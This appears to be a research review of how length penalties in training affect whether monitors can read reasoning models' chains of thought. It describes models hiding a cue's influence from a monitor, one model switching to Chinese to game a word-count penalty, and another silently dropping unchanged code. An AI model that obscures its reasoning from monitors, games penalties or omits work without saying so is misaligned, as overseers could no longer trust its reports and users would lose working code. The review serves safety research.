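Monitorability is how well a reader of the chain of thought can detect a given property of the model's behavior. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested whether a language model acting as the monitor could detect that a cue in the question had changed the answer.

A monitor can't tell for certain whether a cue caused one particular answer, because the model might have given that answer anyway. The researchers therefore compared how often the model gave the suggested answer with the cue (p₁) and without it (p₀). At least the following share of the suggested answers must be due to the cue:

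$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

Suppose a cue raises the frequency of an answer from 20% to 50%. Then R is 0.6, so a good monitor should report an influence in at least 60% of the responses that give this answer. If it does so in only 45%, its detection rate is 0.45 ÷ 0.6, or 0.75. The final score is the detection rate multiplied by a measure of how well the monitor avoids false alarms. If the monitor correctly reports no influence 90% of the time, both with and without the cue, the score is 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68.

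This metric comes from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025). In their version, a monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25. They also found that monitorability tends to rise as models reason longer.

One test was for sycophancy, the habit of adjusting an answer to please the user. In one task, the model had to judge whether tax credits for clean energy were sound economic policy, while other material revealed the user's politics. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its untrained version, although some chains of thought were 70% shorter. Even the shortest chains began by summarizing the user's profile and linked the answer to the user's views.

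The other test used 150 medical questions with an added sentence that favored a wrong option, such as a claim that most colleagues believed it. The scores of most trained models fell by 0.1 or less. L1 with a target of 512 tokens lowered the score by more than 0.2 on all three models, and from 0.87 to 0.62 on Qwen3-4B.

The reasoning could hide the cue's influence. Among responses that gave the suggested answer, the monitor judged that the model had ignored the cue in 6% for untrained Qwen3-8B and 40% under L1's lowest target. In one question, a teenager develops muscle rigidity and a high temperature after surgery and needs dantrolene, but the cue says that doctors most often choose cyproheptadine. Both models chose cyproheptadine. The untrained model named the cue as its reason, while the L1 model gave only a medical argument.

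Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the cue only as support for a conclusion it seemed to have reached on medical grounds. Such responses rose from 11% to 37%. A reader could still see the cue but had no reason to think it had determined the answer.

Training also sometimes made the cues more persuasive. At L1's lowest target, a claim about colleagues' beliefs raised the chance that Qwen3-4B would give the suggested answer by 31 percentage points, compared with 21 before training. The monitor also became worse at detecting the cue's influence at this setting. The models did not become more sycophantic.

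Even the higher scores may overstate what a monitor would catch in practice, because the researchers gave their monitor the exact cue to look for. A monitor of a working agent would often not have that information.

How much training shortens the reasoning seems to matter more than how short the reasoning is. With L1's lowest target, Olmo3-7B wrote longer chains of thought than Qwen3-8B did with ThinkPrune, yet it scored 0.49 to Qwen3-8B's 0.83. Across all settings, monitorability tended to fall more when the reasoning had shortened more relative to the same untrained model's, with a correlation of 0.68.

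The three L1 targets on Qwen3-4B provide cleaner evidence because they use the same trained model and differ only in the length requested in the prompt. Monitorability fell slightly at a target of 3,000 tokens, more at 1,000 and most at 512. This agrees with what Yang and colleagues found by prompting alone. When they set a token budget, reasoning fell from 78% to 33% of Qwen3-8B's response, and the model became less likely to mention the cues that had influenced it.

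### Why another study found more honesty

Feron and a co-author found that length penalties made models' reasoning mention influences on their answers more often. The researchers gave their trained models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they used a language model to judge whether the reasoning said that the answer depended on the hint. Such statements became more common as the penalty shortened the reasoning.

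Part of the disagreement may come from how much the models compressed their reasoning. The strongest penalty in these experiments left about 15% of Qwen3-4B's original output. In Lewis-Lim and colleagues' MATH-500 results, Kimi's reward left 16% of the same model's reasoning, and L1's lowest target left 8%. The large loss of monitorability appeared only at that target, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. They also used different measures, and only Lewis-Lim and colleagues counted false alarms.

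The results also depend on what counts as an admission. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025) reported that length penalties reduced faithfulness, based on whether the reasoning contained words such as "Stanford" or "professor". Feron and the co-author largely reproduced that result by counting the same words. When they checked whether the reasoning claimed to rely on the hint, the same models showed the opposite trend. Reasoning can mention the professor and then state that the model will work out the answer independently. Counting words would also miss the change in Qwen3-4B on the medical questions, where the reasoning still mentioned the cue but no longer gave it as the reason for the answer.

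None of this explains why admissions about the hint increased. They were often more common in shorter responses even before training, but with the strongest penalty, the change in length accounted for only about 41% of the increase.

### When the necessary reasoning no longer fits

A short chain of thought usually has room for the one sentence it takes to admit that a cue influenced an answer, but it may not have room for a long calculation. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes between monitoring for an influence, meaning why a model gave an answer, and monitoring for a process, meaning the steps it took to get there. The tests with user opinions and medical cues concern influences.

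Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict*, predict when a penalty will make reasoning harder to monitor. They separate the reward for the final answer from the reward for the text of the chain of thought. The two conflict if no text can both earn a high text reward and describe the work that a good answer requires. Otherwise, the reasoning should stay readable. For example, a model that must write in capital letters can still explain what it is doing.

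They tested this with a task that requires a model to follow a series of coin flips and report the final state. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 50 flips and the model needs five tokens to record each one. With a limit of 300 tokens, it can write out every flip in plain language. With a limit of 100, it must abbreviate, skip some flips, or keep track without writing. In the experiment, a length penalty that conflicted with the task led the model to use abbreviations that readers could no longer interpret reliably. Monitorability fell sharply, but it stayed high when rewards did not conflict with the task. Models also found the conflicting rewards harder to learn, which may be why mild penalties often do little harm.

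This account fits most of the results from Lewis-Lim and colleagues. A sentence about the user's politics fits within a short answer, so sycophancy stayed visible. A hard medical question may need most of a 512-token budget for the medical argument, leaving less room to explain the role of the cue. The account would also explain why relative compression matters more than length. A model that normally writes 3,000 tokens has to leave out much more to fit into 800 than a model that normally writes 1,000.

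The account doesn't explain the loss of consistency. The reasoning about diabetes was still easily long enough to mention glucose, and it did, but the model's answers followed that reasoning less reliably.

Models can also satisfy a length penalty in ways its designers did not intend. In *Reasoning Under Pressure*, MacDermott, Wei and colleagues (2025) penalized the number of words in the chain of thought. Lewis-Lim and colleagues report that this had no consistent effect on monitorability, but that some models learned to reason in Chinese to get a better score. Written Chinese doesn't normally put spaces between words, so a program that uses spaces to count words would count very few. The switch might not affect a monitor that reads Chinese, but it could keep a human who doesn't from following the reasoning. Counting tokens would remove this loophole, although abbreviations like those in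 the coin-flip task would still lower the count.

A model can also leave out part of its work without saying so. Feron and a co-author asked models to move one function out of a block of code and return the whole block. After training with a length penalty, their most compressed model often stopped copying once it had made the important change. A language model that read the chain of thought found no sign of this decision. When the researchers rearranged the code to require changes in later parts too, the model included those parts, so it was omitting only text that needed no changes. A user who pasted the result over the original file would still lose working code.

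### From mathematics problems to agents

Lewis-Lim and colleagues used online reinforcement learning on mathematics instead of training on preference pairs, and they did not test tasks in which an agent acts over many steps. They considered SHADE-Arena, which hides a harmful side task inside a complex assignment, but even models with 32 billion parameters couldn't complete its tasks reliably enough to give useful results.

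Of the three penalties, Kimi's reward is the closest to WebThinker's length criterion, because both compare attempts at the same question. But its effects varied too much to support a prediction, with faithfulness rising by about three points on Qwen3-8B and falling by about nine on each of the other two models. WebThinker also uses length only as its last tie-breaker, which may weaken the pressure. In ChainPrune, Pan and colleagues applied preference pairs directly to reasoning length, but they measured accuracy and wasted steps, not consistency or hidden influences.

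Inconsistency could matter more for an agent than for a model that answers one question. Untrained Olmo3-7B gave its most common answer 91.9% of the time, but only 83.2% of the time with L1 and a target of 3,000 tokens. If an agent were equally consistent at each of ten independent decisions, its chance of making its usual choice every time would fall from 43% to 16%. Real decisions depend on each other, and some unusual choices are harmless, so this calculation only illustrates how quickly small differences can compound.

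An agent's monitor can read the tool calls and their results as well as the reasoning. If a misleading web page influenced the answer, that page is in the record of tool calls. But only the reasoning can show why the agent trusted that page over another one. A tool-call penalty can also shrink the record, since an answer from memory leaves no search query or source to inspect.

To test this directly, researchers could train two agents on sets of preference pairs that differ only in whether length breaks ties. They could then give both agents the same research tasks, running each task several times with and without a misleading claim in one search result. They would need to record how often the claim changed the answer, how often the agents acknowledged this in their reasoning, and how much the answers varied without the claim.
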